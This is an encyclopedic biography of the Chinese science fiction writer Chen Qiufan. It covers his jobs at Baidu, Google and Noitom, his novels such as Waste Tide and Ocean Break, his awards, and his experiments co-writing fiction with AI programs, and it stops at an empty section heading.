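# Chen Qiufan: from Google and Baidu to science fiction

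## Education and jobs in the technology industry, 1981–2017

Chen Qiufan (陈楸帆), born on 30 November 1981 in Shantou, on the south coast of China, is a science fiction writer. His best-known books are the novel *Waste Tide* (2013) and *AI 2041* (2021), which he wrote with Kai-Fu Lee, a former president of Google China. Hong Kong Metropolitan University's staff page, *Mr. Chen Qiufan Stanley*, lists him as an assistant professor. Before he wrote full-time, he worked for about eleven years at technology companies, first at Baidu, which runs China's main search engine, then at Google's China office, at Baidu again, and finally at Noitom, a Beijing start-up that works on motion capture and virtual reality.

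Chen's years in the technology industry shape how people see him. Lee told Yi-Ling Liu, for the Wired magazine profile *Sci-Fi Writer or Prophet?* (2021), that he wanted a co-author "who understands the technology but can also tell a good story". The internet company Tencent once put Chen on a panel with biophysicists to predict the future of genetic engineering, because he had written a story about genetically modified rats. Chen also draws on this background himself in *人工智能时代的科幻创作* (2025), an article on writing science fiction in the age of AI, where he introduces himself as both a creator and an observer of technology.

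Chen's jobs in the technology industry were in advertising, marketing and product strategy. His published biographies and interviews include no engineering jobs or AI research, although "former Google employee" may suggest a programmer to some readers. He saw from the inside how companies present new technology to its intended customers.

His Mandarin name is Chen Qiufan, and in English he often goes by Stanley Chan. According to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Chen Qiufan*, "Chan" reflects the influence of Cantonese, the main Chinese language of Guangdong, his home province. He is also called Stanley Chen, as in the title of RADII's *Author Stanley Chen on Collaborating with AI*.

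### Science fiction in China when he began

Chen's early stories appeared in Science Fiction World, a Chengdu magazine that organises the Galaxy Award, China's oldest science fiction prize, founded in 1985. The World Chinese Science Fiction Association, a body of writers and fans, first presented the Xingyun Award in August 2010. The prize is unrelated to the American Nebula Award, but English-language biographies of Chen tend to credit him with "Chinese Nebula Awards" because *xingyun* means "nebula".

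The magazine nearly closed before Chen was old enough to write for it. According to Kun's *But Some of Us Are Looking at the Stars*, a set of profiles of Chinese science fiction writers, it began as *Scientific Art and Literature* during a thaw that lasted from 1978 to 1983, with a first issue of 150,000 copies. In 1983 the *People's Daily* attacked science fiction as "spiritual pollution". A national campaign followed that forced magazines to stop printing the genre, and most of them closed. The Chengdu magazine survived with 30,000 subscribers and for a while ran strange-but-true anecdotes to attract readers. Its circulation later peaked at roughly 400,000. Some of that growth was luck. In 1999 it published pieces on memory transplantation just before the national university entrance examination, which had an essay question on the same subject.

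Chen's first story came out in 1997, between Chinese science fiction's low point and its peak. According to Yi-Ling Liu, the genre then had a small circle of devoted fans, and outsiders dismissed it as frivolous reading for children. Its leading authors kept day jobs. Liu Cixin, who later wrote *The Three-Body Problem*, was a computer engineer at a power plant in Shanxi province. Han Song reported for Xinhua, the state news agency, and wrote his fiction between four and six in the morning. Chen also wrote around office hours for more than a decade, as Chinese science fiction writers normally did.

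### Shantou and "The Bait"

Shantou lies in the Chaoshan region of Guangdong, near enough to Hong Kong that foreign films and books came in easily. Chen's father, an engineer, brought home novels by Arthur C. Clarke and Isaac Asimov. As a teenager Chen watched a film a day and bought bootleg discs of *Blade Runner* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*. The city was also old-fashioned. In *On the Algorithm Behind Reality, Religion and Science Fiction Writing* (Cigarini, 2019), Chen says he grew up in an almost wholly Buddhist environment, where people ordered their lives by ritual and also used the latest electronic devices every day.

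Chen started writing at eight or nine. His first published story, "The Bait", appeared in Science Fiction World in 1997, the year he turned sixteen. In the story, aliens come to Earth and, instead of invading, hand out advanced technology that gives people whatever they ask for. The gift is a trap that works through consumption, as people come to depend on it and end up as the aliens' slaves. Chen gave this summary to Haime (2022), in *Chen Qiufan on Science Fiction as a Weapon of Storytelling*, and added that something very similar was now happening to people in real life.

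Chen wrote "The Bait" in secondary school, nearly a decade before his first technology job, so the wariness about technology in his writing did not originate in the industry. When Haime asked what had made him switch from technology to science fiction, he answered that science fiction had instead made him want to be a technology person, and that a job at a company like Google had been a dream of his youth.

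### Peking University and a property firm in Shenzhen

Chen had good marks in physics but studied Chinese literature at Peking University, one of China's most selective universities. He took a second degree there in film arts and graduated in 2004.

Some accounts say he also holds a qualification in integrated marketing communications from a programme run by the University of Hong Kong and Tsinghua University. This would suit his later jobs, but Yi-Ling Liu's profile does not mention it. Nor does *Chinese Writers Lectures (1)* (2024), a Hong Kong Polytechnic University lecture notice that lists his education as Peking University's Chinese department and School of Arts. Without a statement from Chen or either university, the qualification remains unconfirmed.

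His first job after graduation was in sales at a property company in Shenzhen, the fast-growing city across the border from Hong Kong, and he hated it. On a trip to the tourist town of Lijiang in this period, he noticed how many of the other visitors were burned-out city workers like himself, and he turned the observation into the story "The Fish of Lijiang" (2006). In 2012 he wrote on Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site, that promotional material for real estate still made him feel sick, and that property advertisements in China seemed to him "the biggest fraud of the century". Quartz's profile *China's William Gibson is a sci-fi writer wrestling with problems* quotes the remark and dates his move into the technology industry to 2006.

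### Baidu, Google, Baidu

Chen went first to Baidu, where he worked in advertising. His start there in 2006 is inferred from two sources, Yi-Ling Liu for the order of his employers and Quartz for the year. This is consistent with Chen's recollection in Lightspeed's *Author Spotlight* that he was living and working in Beijing's central business district in 2006, when he began to outline a story about smog. He did not name his employer.

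From Baidu he moved to a marketing job at Google China. The year he moved is unknown, which is the largest gap in the record of his working life. Quartz reports that he was working at Google when he published his story collection *Censored* in 2011, a year after the company shut its Chinese search engine because it would no longer comply with government censorship. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction dates the book to 2012. He therefore joined Google after 2006 and no later than 2012.

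Locus' *Small Blue Planet* (2013), the notes to a podcast episode on Chinese science fiction, describes Chen as an "online advertising strategist". Douban's *About Stanley* and Paper Republic's *Chen Qiufan*, both from around 2013, give the same job title and add that he lives in Beijing and works for Google China. By then he had published more than thirty stories since 2004, along with a novella and a first novel, all written in his spare time.

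In 2013 he went back to Baidu, this time in product marketing and strategy, and stayed for two years. The job differed somewhat from selling advertising, since a product marketer works on how a company describes a product and to whom.

Short biographies of Chen disagree about this period, though less than it first appears. The Douban and Paper Republic notes list only Google as an employer because he was working there when they were written. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction, whose entry was updated in 2025, also leaves out Baidu, and a reader who relied on it would miss his first and third technology jobs.

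Sources also differ on how long Chen worked in the industry. XPRIZE's *Chen Qiufan*, a page from the foundation that runs technology prize contests, gives "nearly ten years" at Google and Baidu. Samovar, a magazine of translated speculative fiction, and the EU-China International Literary Festival's *Chen Qiufan* give the same figure but include "other corporations". *Chen Qiufan* from JABberwocky Literary Agency, which represents him, gives "over ten years". The agency's figure is higher because it includes Noitom, which brings the total to about eleven years, compared with about nine at Baidu and Google from 2006 to 2015.

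### Noitom

In 2015 Chen joined Noitom, a company that works mainly in motion capture. Motion capture records a person's movements so that a computer can reproduce them in a film, a game or a virtual-reality scene.

Published accounts give him at least five different positions there. Yi-Ling Liu writes that he joined the marketing team. XPRIZE, Samovar and the literary festival all call him a vice president, and Quartz calls him "chief marketing officer". The World Economic Forum's *Chen Qiufan* describes him as a "founding member" of the company, and Cigarini calls him its CEO in one of her questions.

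The fullest version of his title at Noitom, "VP of Branding & Communication", appears on a speaker page at FoodTalks, a website for the food industry. This is a senior marketing post, which an English-language reporter could fairly render as chief marketing officer. The other two titles are harder to accept. "CEO" occurs only in Cigarini's question. Chen did not take it up in his reply, and the biographical note under the same interview lists him as vice president. "Founding member" is hard to reconcile with Yi-Ling Liu's account, in which he joined an existing start-up after nine years elsewhere.

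Chen told Cigarini that his marketing work involved frequent discussions with research and development staff. He had to present what they were making in a way that users and the market would understand and find attractive. He thought this resembled writing science fiction, where a writer also has to understand how a technology works and then turn it into "vivid and attractive storytelling".

Chen told RADII that his years at Baidu and Google left him with friends in AI. Lee was one of them. The jobs also gave him material for his fiction. Quartz points out that *Waste Tide*, which he wrote in 2011 and 2012, contains a device much like Google Glass, a pair of computerised spectacles.

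### Leaving the industry

Chen has given more than one reason for leaving. To Yi-Ling Liu he described a gradual disenchantment. The idealism of technology companies had attracted him, above all their belief that a product, once refined and spread widely enough, could change the lives of billions of people. He came to sense that these ideals were "ultimately hollow at the core". To Haime he put it more bluntly: he was tired of being an employee of technology giants and wanted to write for himself. He recalled that his friend and translator Ken Liu, then a legal consultant on technology cases, quit his own day job at almost the same time. (Chen's last employer was a start-up and hardly a giant, so the complaint presumably reaches back to Baidu and Google.)

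In 2015 Liu Cixin became the first Chinese writer to win a Hugo Award, the best-known international prize in the genre, and film studios, publishers and technology companies began to court science fiction authors. By 2021, when Yi-Ling Liu wrote her profile, the Chinese science fiction business was worth 66 billion yuan (about $10 billion), including films, games and theme parks. Chen could leave a salaried job in the late 2010s with better prospects than any Chinese science fiction writer had when "The Bait" came out.

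The usual date for his departure is 2017. Yi-Ling Liu and The World of Chinese's *Sci-Fi Luminary Chen Qiufan on AI and Chinese Literature Abroad* both give that year, and Chen told Haime in February 2022 that he had become a full-time writer five years before. In the Quartz profile, however, he still works at Noitom and is "planning to quit". That profile must date from 2018, since it gives box-office figures for 2017 and Chen's age as 36. In Cigarini's interview, published in April 2019, he also says he works for a virtual-reality start-up, although the conversation may have taken place months earlier. His agents' biography, written while the English edition of *Waste Tide* was still forthcoming, already describes his job at Noitom as being in the past.

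Chen probably kept some position at Noitom into 2018, since an article written at the time is usually better evidence for a date than a round number recalled later. He may also have left gradually, which would explain both versions. By the time Quartz interviewed him, he had set up a production studio to adapt his stories for the screen and was developing an online series with iQiyi, one of China's largest video-streaming services, while still writing fiction on his commute.

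## Fiction, translation by Ken Liu, and awards

While he still had office jobs, Chen also developed a theory of his fiction, which he calls science fiction realism. In his view, science fiction can describe parts of present reality that mainstream fiction leaves out.

### Science fiction realism

Chen explained the idea in a December 2022 essay for the Hong Kong journal *Twenty-First Century*. He recalled telling a forum at the 2012 Xingyun Awards that science fiction had become "the greatest realism" of the present, because it gave the imagination a window onto realities missing from mainstream literature. He acknowledged a tactical purpose, to find a way forward for Chinese science fiction. Some interviews date the speech to 2013, but the essay is better evidence because Chen names the event in it and adds that he finished *Waste Tide* the same year.

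Chen credits the term to Zheng Wenguang, often called the father of Chinese science fiction, who used it in a speech on 12 November 1981, less than three weeks before Chen was born. Zheng said that science fiction reflects real life like a refracting mirror, while other fiction reflects it like a flat one. He was taking a side in a dispute over whether the genre belonged to science or to literature. The science side won, which by Chen's account ended a boom that had lasted only five years.

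Chen criticized the taste of Chinese readers. Most of them, he wrote, knew and liked only the "golden age" science fiction of the 1940s and 1950s, by writers such as Asimov, Heinlein and Clarke, with its faith in science and reason. That fiction developed while America was spending heavily on rockets and atomic energy, and it suited the mood of China from the 1980s to the early 2000s. Chen also blamed readers' taste on a school system, copied from the Soviet Union in the 1950s, that separates arts pupils from science pupils. He thought this taste had kept the market small and discouraged writers from trying other subjects.

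Chen also works differently from a mainstream realist, who keeps to things that exist. He told Yi-Ling Liu that he often begins like "an anthropologist conducting fieldwork". He then moves his observations into what he calls the "hyperreal", where fact and fantasy blur. The society in the story stays recognisable, and an invented technology exaggerates some feature of it. In the South China Morning Post's *Why Chinese science fiction is having more than a moment*, he compared the effect to a hall of mirrors, in which people see themselves distorted and so understand their position better.

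In July 2026 Chen restated the idea for the newspaper China Education Daily. He said his original claim had been mostly intuition. He still thought science fiction could describe facts that the structure of society hides, but he added that stories could also help people rethink reality. If enough people came to agree, he said, this could become a force for changing it. He also argued that science fiction keeps up with the present better than traditional realism, because nobody can now talk, travel or work without technology.

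The last argument gives a reason to put technology into novels but not to invent any, since a mainstream novelist can give every character a smartphone without writing science fiction. The claim about changing reality is also hard to reconcile with what Chen said in London in 2019, in a talk that the journal Vector later published as *Why did I Write a Science Fiction Novel about E-waste?* (2021). He complained that people in China expected the genre to serve too many practical purposes, when it was "just a narrative style and technique".

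### "The Fish of Lijiang"

The story inspired by Chen's trip to Lijiang follows an office worker whose employer sends him there on compulsory therapeutic leave. He finds that the blue sky and the fish in the streams are artificial. He has an affair with a nurse and learns that she slept with him only to "harmonize" their biorhythms.

Chen based the setting and the exhausted visitors on real life. His main invention is a technology that changes how fast people feel time passing. According to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction, companies use it to get more work out of their staff, and powerful people use it to lengthen their lives. Chen told Quartz that the story was about "Chinese people's anxiety about speed" and the fear of falling behind others. The story is convincing as science fiction realism because the technology turns a common complaint, that work consumes people's lives, into something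 employers literally do.

"The Fish of Lijiang" first appeared in *Science Fiction World* in May 2006, according to both the Encyclopedia and Tangent Online's *Clarkesworld #59, August 2011*, a review of the magazine issue that carried the translation. Some online reference pages give May 2009, with an English version in *The Magazine of Fantasy & Science Fiction* in 2013, but those details belong to another of Chen's stories, "The Year of the Rat". Quartz places "The Smog Society" in 2006, but that is the year Chen began to outline it, and it may have appeared later.

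### *Waste Tide*

In 2011, on a visit home to Shantou, Chen met a friend who worked for an American waste-disposal company. The friend told him about Guiyu, a town about an hour's drive away that recycled electronic waste from around the world. The company wanted to bring in cleaner technology, but the local government kept obstructing it. Chen looked at pictures online, then visited the town. He recalled in the London talk that workers without protection were picking through cables and components for metal, and that the soil, water and air were all contaminated.

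The novel turns Guiyu into Silicon Isle. In Mandarin, the two names differ only in the tone of the first syllable, and the real one means "precious island". Three families control the island's recycling trade and exploit its migrant workers, whom the locals call "waste people". An American executive, Scott Brandle, arrives to persuade officials to let his company take over the trade, much as the friend's employer had hoped to do. His interpreter, Kaizong, grew up on the island and falls in love with Mimi, one of the waste workers. A virus from a secret wartime project infects Mimi through a discarded helmet and turns her into a cyborg who can send her mind into other machines. She leads the workers in revolt.

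Chen also invented much of the rubbish. The workers of Silicon Isle take apart artificial limbs and eyes that rich people have thrown away for newer models. He invented less of the social order. In 2022 he told Bhatia, an editor of the magazine Strange Horizons, that the novel "exactly reflects" what he saw in Guiyu, including the "numb residents" and a local government driven by growth figures.

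Chen said in London that he wrote a novel about this rather than a piece of reporting because science fiction works as metaphor and so reaches readers in other countries. A reader abroad who would skip a report on one Chinese town may read a novel and think about garbage workers they have never met. In his 2022 essay, he says that readers in Thailand, South Africa, India and the United States wrote to him, and that some had changed how they lived and shopped. These letters came from people the book had already moved, so they are weak evidence of a wider effect.

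Yi-Ling Liu points out that readers can read the novel as an attack on the Chinese government's environmental failures, a criticism of American hypocrisy, a manifesto against global consumerism, or an apolitical story about post-human consciousness. Each reading has some support.

The first was common early on. Gawker's *A Novel About A Dystopian Future China Wins the Chinese Nebula Awards* (2013) found a dark view of a corrupt near-future China in the book, and Chen's own description of Guiyu's officials fits that reading. But he rejects it. He told Quartz that his stories reflect China's reality, good and bad, and do not attack its system. In London, after the government banned imports of 24 types of waste in 2018, he praised it for leading the reform of recycling. Conditions in Guiyu have improved since, though heavy metals remain in the soil. The novel came out five years before the ban,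 so his later praise is weak evidence of how the book portrays the officials of its own time.

The case against America is based on where the waste came from. Chen told Bhatia that most of the waste he saw came from the European Union or the United States, and that some of it was smuggled. He also cited the Basel Action Network, a campaign group that hid GPS trackers in old American equipment in 2016 and found that about a third of American electronic waste ended up in developing countries. After the Chinese ban, much of the trade moved to Thailand, Malaysia and the Philippines.

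Chen encourages a reading centered on consumerism, which fits the plot best because it covers the families, the officials, the American company and the distant buyers. He goes too far when he says that "all of us are equally responsible". A person who replaces a phone every year bears more of the blame than a migrant who strips the old one for wages, and Chen himself says in the same answer that some people benefit from the arrangement while others suffer from it.

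Readers differ over the ending too. Mia Chen Ma, who questioned Chen in London, saw no way out in it, with islands of garbage still drifting on the ocean currents. Bhatia thought collective action finally brought some progress. Chen told Ma he had deliberately avoided a happy ending because China had no complete solution yet and he wanted readers to leave with some regret. He called this ambiguity part of science fiction realism.

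The literary scholar Liu Xi raises a more serious objection in an article on technology, gender and the cyborg, arguing that *Waste Tide* uses Mimi, a poor woman from the Third World, to uphold humanist values and risks reducing her to a symbol with a fixed female essence. This bears directly on the theory, because a book that sets out to make unseen people visible falls short if its most important worker stands for an idea more than for herself.

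### Ken Liu's translations

Chen became friends with Ken Liu, an American science fiction writer born in Lanzhou, China, after sending him a fan email about his story "The Algorithms for Love", which Chen had read in an online magazine. Yi-Ling Liu dates the email to 2008, but *Why Is Chinese Sci-Fi Everywhere Now?* (Alter, 2019), a New York Times profile of Ken Liu, dates it to 2009.

Chen had paid a translation company for an English version of "The Fish of Lijiang", and he asked Liu's opinion of it. Liu told Tsu, in *Paper Animals*, that it was accurate but lacked Chen's voice and wit. Liu offered to improve it, in 2010 by Alter's account and in 2011 by Yi-Ling Liu's. He had worked as a programmer, and he soon decided that fixing someone else's translation was as bad as fixing someone else's code, so he discarded it and started again. The American magazine Clarkesworld published his translation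 in August 2011, the first it had ever bought.

In July 2012 the story won the short-form prize of the Science Fiction and Fantasy Translation Awards. The judges, quoted on Ken Liu's website in *Update on SF & F Translation Awards* (Liu 2012), praised it as a convincing extrapolation of thirty years of economic and social change in China. Liu had never meant to translate, but the response persuaded him to look for English-language readers for his other Chinese friends.

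Chen also played a small part in the English publication of *The Three-Body Problem*. At the World Science Fiction Convention in Chicago, he and the translator Wang Meizi told Liz Gorinsky, an editor at the New York publisher Tor, that Ken Liu was translating the novel. Tor had not known of the translation and later bought the book. It came out in 2014, and by 2019 it and its two sequels had sold nearly nine million copies.

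*The Three-Body Problem* would probably have found an English translator even without "The Fish of Lijiang." A state-owned Chinese company already held the translation rights and had approached two other translators, who recommended Liu. But Liu's shorter translations gave English-language readers a much wider view of the genre than one bestseller could. By the end of 2019 he had translated five novels and more than fifty shorter works by dozens of authors. The scholar Mingwei Song told Alter that few people outside China had noticed the rise of its science fiction until those translations made it "suddenly" visible.

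*Waste Tide* was one of the five novels. Chen had expected the English edition in early 2018, but Tor published it in April 2019. A British company bought the film rights in 2015, when only some chapters existed in English. By 2019 it had a fairly complete script but had not begun filming. Liu told Quartz that Chen was often hard to translate because of his voice, which Liu called "very wry, very mordant, very sharp". He said the stories can seem cynical but have "a humanistic heart".

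### *Ocean Break* and *Raging Yingge*

In 2019 Chen said he was writing a sequel to *Waste Tide* that would deal with "spiritual garbage" as well as the physical kind. Three years later he told Bhatia that its working title was *Cipher Gaia* and that it would cover climate change, the oceans, indigenous culture and the metaverse. *Ocean Break* (刹海), first published in the literary magazine *Huacheng* in 2025, covers so many of these subjects that it is probably the same project under a new name.

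The novel is set in the middle of this century, as the seas rise. In *17th Chinese Nebula Awards honor the year's best amid growing AI tide*, Zhang (2026) describes a socially anxious girl who travels to an artificial island, built on indigenous ruins, to recover her grandfather's memories from electronic waste. Discarded data has meanwhile given rise to a deranged artificial intelligence. Chen again drew on something he had seen. China Youth Daily traces part of the book to his visit to a United Nations climate conference, where he was struck by the irony that rich countries had promised a fund for climate damage but the money kept failing to arrive.

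Chen told Li (2026), in *Interview with Chinese sci-fi writer*, that reality caught up with some of the book's near-future details while he was working on it. ChatGPT spread around the world during that time, and brain–computer interfaces were already in human trials. The unpaid climate fund has dated less than the technology.

In the second half of 2024, Chen began *Raging Yingge* (英歌沸腾), a trilogy for young readers set much further from the present. Global Times' *Chinese sci-fi writer brings Chaoshan culture to the cosmos* (2026) describes its setting, Chao Planet, where the descendants of migrants from Chaoshan, Chen's home region, still worship the sea goddess Mazu and perform Yingge, a Chaoshan folk dance. A girl named Mei Ying defies a ban and learns the dance to save her injured brother. She discovers that its rhythms act on an invisible quantum field, which draws her into a crisis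 that threatens her civilisation.

Chen has several reasons for the change. He told China Education Daily that Chinese writers had long imitated Western science fiction, and that he saw history and traditions as what China had and America lacked. Teaching and meeting schoolchildren had also convinced him that books could still change how they saw the world, at an age when screens compete for their attention. The setting also draws on his childhood. He grew up beside Shantou's Small Park, a plaza ringed by century-old arcades, and Chao Planet has arcades too. He told the Shanghai newspaper 新民晚报 (2026) that the folk festivals where he grew up expressed a way of understanding people's place in nature.

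The trilogy is harder to see as science fiction realism. Chen says that all science fiction, even a story about an alien invasion, is really about the present, and that sending a tradition into space tests whether people still need it. If that is enough to make a story realist, the term also covers golden age stories and no longer distinguishes the kind of writing he was defending in 2012. *Waste Tide* and "The Fish of Lijiang" fit a narrower and more useful meaning, in which the author starts from a particular place and changes a few things about it.

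### Awards

Chen won both of China's main science fiction prizes for *Ocean Break* within ten weeks. On 11 September 2026 it shared the Galaxy Award for best original book with Wang Nuonuo's 脑洞问答机, as the Beijing newspaper 新京报 reported in *第37届银河奖揭晓，最佳长篇小说奖空缺* (2026). The jury gave no prize for best novel that year, but this doesn't necessarily reflect on *Ocean Break*, which won in a separate category. On 15 November, in Chengdu, it won the gold Xingyun Award for best novel. In his acceptance speech Chen called science fiction a prison of memory and a window left open for the future, and said it was no prophecy machine.

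The table lists the prizes that have a firm date and a named work. The 2021 entry comes from Locus' *11th Chinese Nebula Awards Winners* (2021).

| Date | Prize | Work |
|---|---|---|
| July 2012 | Science Fiction and Fantasy Translation Award, short form (with Ken Liu) | "The Fish of Lijiang" |
| October 2013 | Xingyun Award, best novel | *Waste Tide* |
| April 2021 | Xingyun Award, best short story | "In This Moment, We Are Happy" |
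| September 2026 | Galaxy Award, best original book | *Ocean Break* |
| November 2026 | Xingyun Award, best novel | *Ocean Break* |

Chen has won more awards than these, but accounts differ on whether he has three or seven Galaxy Awards and nine or twelve Xingyun Awards. Li calls the September 2026 prize Chen's seventh Galaxy Award, so seven is the most recent figure, and three is probably an old count that later biographies copied. The Xingyun totals may differ for the same reason, or because some writers count only gold prizes while others include silver ones and nominations. Neither Xingyun total is reliable without a list of works and years to support it.

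He won an early prize from Taiwan for a story written entirely in Classical Chinese, which the Encyclopedia compares to writing in Middle English. His awards record in English is short. The Science Fiction Awards Database lists the 2012 win, a nomination for the translation of "The Flower of Shazui", and ninth place for *Waste Tide* among first novels in a poll of Locus readers.

Chen may also have won the Mao Dun Newcomer Award, a general literary prize for writers and critics aged 45 or under, but this needs confirmation from the organisers, and the year is uncertain. Under the rules of the award's fourth round, a foundation belonging to the China Writers Association, the official national body for writers, runs it with two partners in Zhejiang province. The rules provide for twenty winners every two years, half of them online novelists.

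## Writing with AI and producing AI-assisted drama

Chen began writing with AI in 2017, about five years before ChatGPT came out. At first he fitted paragraphs from a crude program into his stories. By 2025 he was using a language model, a program that generates text from patterns learned from large amounts of writing, at almost every stage of a story. He calls the model a collaborator, but his method still relies on a person to prompt it and to select and rewrite its output.

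### The 2017 program

In 2017 the publisher CITIC Press asked Chen for a collection of stories about people and AI, which became *The Algorithms for Life* (人生算法). He wondered why he shouldn't use an AI in the writing too. Chen told the magazine China Newsweek in August 2026 that he took the idea to Wang Yonggang, a former Google colleague who also wrote science fiction. Wang was then executive director of the AI institute at Sinovation Ventures, Kai-Fu Lee's investment company. Wang handled the code and Chen supplied the text. RADII credits Lee himself with getting Chen the code, which is consistent with this account because Wang worked for Lee.

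That same year, Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind ChatGPT and most other current language models. Few people had shared usable code for it yet, so Chen and Wang searched technical forums for whatever they could find and built their program from older parts. These included a convolutional network, which picks out patterns in short stretches of text, and a long short-term memory network, which reads text in order and carries forward a limited memory of what came before. They named the program "Chen Qiufan 2.0" and trained it on more than a million Chinese characters of Chen's fiction, which is very little text for a language model. Chen typed in keywords, and the program returned paragraphs.

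The paragraphs were poor. The program mixed up "I", "you" and "he", and could not keep track of who the characters were or how they were related. Chen recalls that the usual roles were almost reversed, because he spent his effort inventing situations to suit the AI.

### "The State of Trance"

Chen got round the problem by writing a story in which bad machine prose made sense. "The State of Trance" takes place while human consciousness is collapsing. The main character decides to return a book to the Shanghai Library before the end, as a last proof of being civilised. The program wrote some of this character's hallucinations and ravings. Chen told RADII that he had also invented "Others" who talk like an AI imitating humans, so that slightly wrong speech would suit them.

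It is unclear how much of the story the program wrote. Chen marked its passages in the text but gave no percentage to China Newsweek or RADII, and Yi-Ling Liu writes only that the story "includes passages generated by the AI". Since the program supplied only part of the hallucinations, its share was probably small.

The Shanghai literary magazine 思南文学选刊 then published a list of fiction scored by an algorithm. "Waiting for Moses" by Mo Yan, winner of the 2012 Nobel Prize in Literature, led until the last day, when "The State of Trance" overtook it. China Newsweek gives the margin as 0.00001 points. Chen told RADII it was 0.001%, which is the same figure if the scores ran from zero to one.

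A gap that small is effectively a tie. Neither account explains what the algorithm measured, so a high score could reflect vocabulary, the rhythm of the plot or something no reader would notice. The algorithm also scored whole stories, so its ranking can't separate the program's sentences from the plot and setting that Chen built around them. Chen joked to RADII that everyone had trusted the algorithm while a Nobel laureate was winning: "what could be wrong?" His own win is at least as good a reason to doubt it. The result shows at most that a story designed to include a few machine-written passages could still match Mo Yan's on one unexplained measure.

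Chen told China Newsweek that he saw human–machine writing reaching a "Sputnik moment", though he still thought people were the driving force of creation. In 2018, he and Han Song had attended a conference on whether AI would write better than people or replace them, organised by the China Writers Association and the team behind Xiaoice, Microsoft's Chinese chatbot. He remembers literary writers such as Li Jingze firmly taking the human side, while only he, Han Song and a few others sided with AI.

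### A larger model in 2020

In 2020 a student team at a Sinovation training camp invited Chen to join its project as a writer. The team trained a model about as large as GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, then trained it further on a large amount of science fiction. They built style filters that imitated authors including Liu Cixin and Han Song. The model could keep a simple plot coherent by itself and usually matched pronouns to the right characters.

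Chen used the model for a project called 共生纪 (roughly, "the age of symbiosis"), in which more than ten science fiction writers and the literary novelist Xiao Bai wrote with it. He thought its prose was close to the human average, with an occasional line that surprised him. One compared Beijing to a black hole, because on its roads you never know where your time has gone. One good line is weak evidence of the model's quality, since it produced many others and Chen and his colleagues chose which ones to remember.

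That October, Lee invited Chen to Sinovation's Beijing office to demonstrate the algorithm that wrote like him and to join a panel on cooperation between AI and people in the arts. By then the two were also writing a book together.

### *AI 2041*

The ten stories in *AI 2041* (2021) are set twenty years ahead, in different cultures. Chen wrote the stories, and Lee wrote commentary on the technology in them. In his 2025 article on science fiction in the age of AI, Chen calls the form half science fiction and half technical white paper. Lee told Yi-Ling Liu that he needed a partner because computer scientists and science fiction writers don't speak the same language, and if he described how speech recognition worked, it would go over people's heads.

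"The Golden Elephant" (一叶知命), set in Mumbai, is about whether AI would widen or close the digital divide between castes. "Gods Behind the Masks" (假面神祇), set in Nigeria, shows how deepfakes (AI-generated fake video or audio of real people) could prolong colonial-era power structures.

Chen and Lee had different instincts about stories. "I tend toward darker endings, and Kai-Fu toward the positive," Chen said while they were still working on the book. Lee thought of a narrative as a series of steps, like a manual, while Chen wanted to keep it ambiguous. The format made room for both approaches by pairing Chen's ambiguous stories with Lee's step-by-step commentary. It probably also restricted Chen, because each story had to contain technology for Lee to explain. In *Waste Tide*, by contrast, Chen had started from a town he had visited and invented the technology to suit it.

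The book won a German prize for business books. The jury presumably judged it more on how well it explained AI to people who might have to make decisions about it than on the quality of Chen's fiction.

### "The Magic Brush" and the co-writing method

Chen was planning a new story during the Spring Festival of 2025, when classical poems and jokes by DeepSeek, a Chinese language model, were all over social media. The story became "The Magic Brush" (神笔), a title that recalls the Chinese tale of Ma Liang, a boy whose brush makes whatever he paints real. In Chen's story, a writer with a creative block turns to an AI writing tool. *When literature meets AI* (Zhu, 2026) dates the writing to the autumn of 2025, but this must be a mistake, because Chen had already discussed the story in his article, published around the middle of that year.

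The article sets out Chen's method in four stages, with "The Magic Brush" as the main example. He first gives the AI an idea and some constraints and asks for several concepts. For this story, he asked it to explore the "algorithmic predicament" of future literary writers, and it returned 15 outlines from different angles. One suggested that human initiative and technology shape each other and so change reality. Chen writes that this idea inspired him and became the structure of the finished story.

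Next, he and the AI built the story's world over repeated conversations. They worked out a timeline for an invented technology called "imagination cybernetics" and the institutional and psychological changes that would follow from it. A novelist might spend weeks on such background, most of which never appears on the page, so it makes sense to share the work with a model trained on a wide range of text.

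He then tests whether the AI can break out of ordinary storytelling, instructing it, for example, to put events out of order, use several narrators or write an "algorithmic stream of consciousness". Finally, he uses it to polish the language and adjust the pace while trying to keep his own style. He compares this stage to working with an editor who never tires, and warns that the author has to stay critical throughout.

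Chen selects and rewrites at every stage. He describes the process as a loop from human consciousness to AI generation to human reconstruction. He told Global Times that he also assigns the AI roles, such as philosopher, scientist or thinker, and holds long conversations with it in those roles. Assigning roles is a simple way to get different answers from the same model, which might otherwise keep giving its most likely one.

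In other accounts of "The Magic Brush", Chen gives the AI less credit. He told China Newsweek that he gave it his idea, asked several times for an outline, and found the directions it offered quite conventional. According to Zhu, he and DeepSeek took turns writing sentences, and whenever it suggested a direction, he deliberately went the other way. Used like this, the model helps a writer identify what readers already expect and avoid it.

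These accounts are hard to reconcile fully. In the article, an AI outline supplies the story's structure, but in the interview Chen says he had to get away from the AI's outlines. Both could be true if one of the 15 outlines was unusual and the rest were dull, or if he accepted the AI's help with the premise but resisted it when writing each sentence. The article also argued for treating AI as a collaborator, which gave Chen a reason to choose an example favorable to AI. Only the records of his conversations with the model could show how much of the plot came from Chen and how much from the model.

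### Telling readers about it

Chen thinks authors have a duty to disclose from the start how they used AI, above all in books for young readers. Another science fiction writer, Hao Jingfang, caused an argument in 2026 when she said that AI writing could make up as much as half of her new novel, 银河学院; she later clarified the remark. Chen told China Newsweek that the real issue was transparency, because writers have an unspoken contract with their readers. He said that writers probably differ only in whether they admit to using AI, and that everyone uses it, at least among the writers he knows of his own age or younger.

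In his early experiments, Chen set every AI paragraph in a different typeface and added footnotes with the model's name and how much he had edited the text. That worked when a program produced separate blocks of text. His current method is much harder to label, because a typeface can't mark an outline, a timeline or a suggestion he rejected. His friend Yang Zhiping has proposed a convention under which creators would label each finished work by its degree of AI involvement. This suits Chen's current method better, though readers would still have to trust the author to label the work accurately.

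Li reports that the 2026 guidelines for the Galaxy Award mentioned scrutiny of AI-generated work that isn't properly labeled. *Ocean Break* was a joint winner of the award that year.

### Thema Mundi and *Black Box Game*

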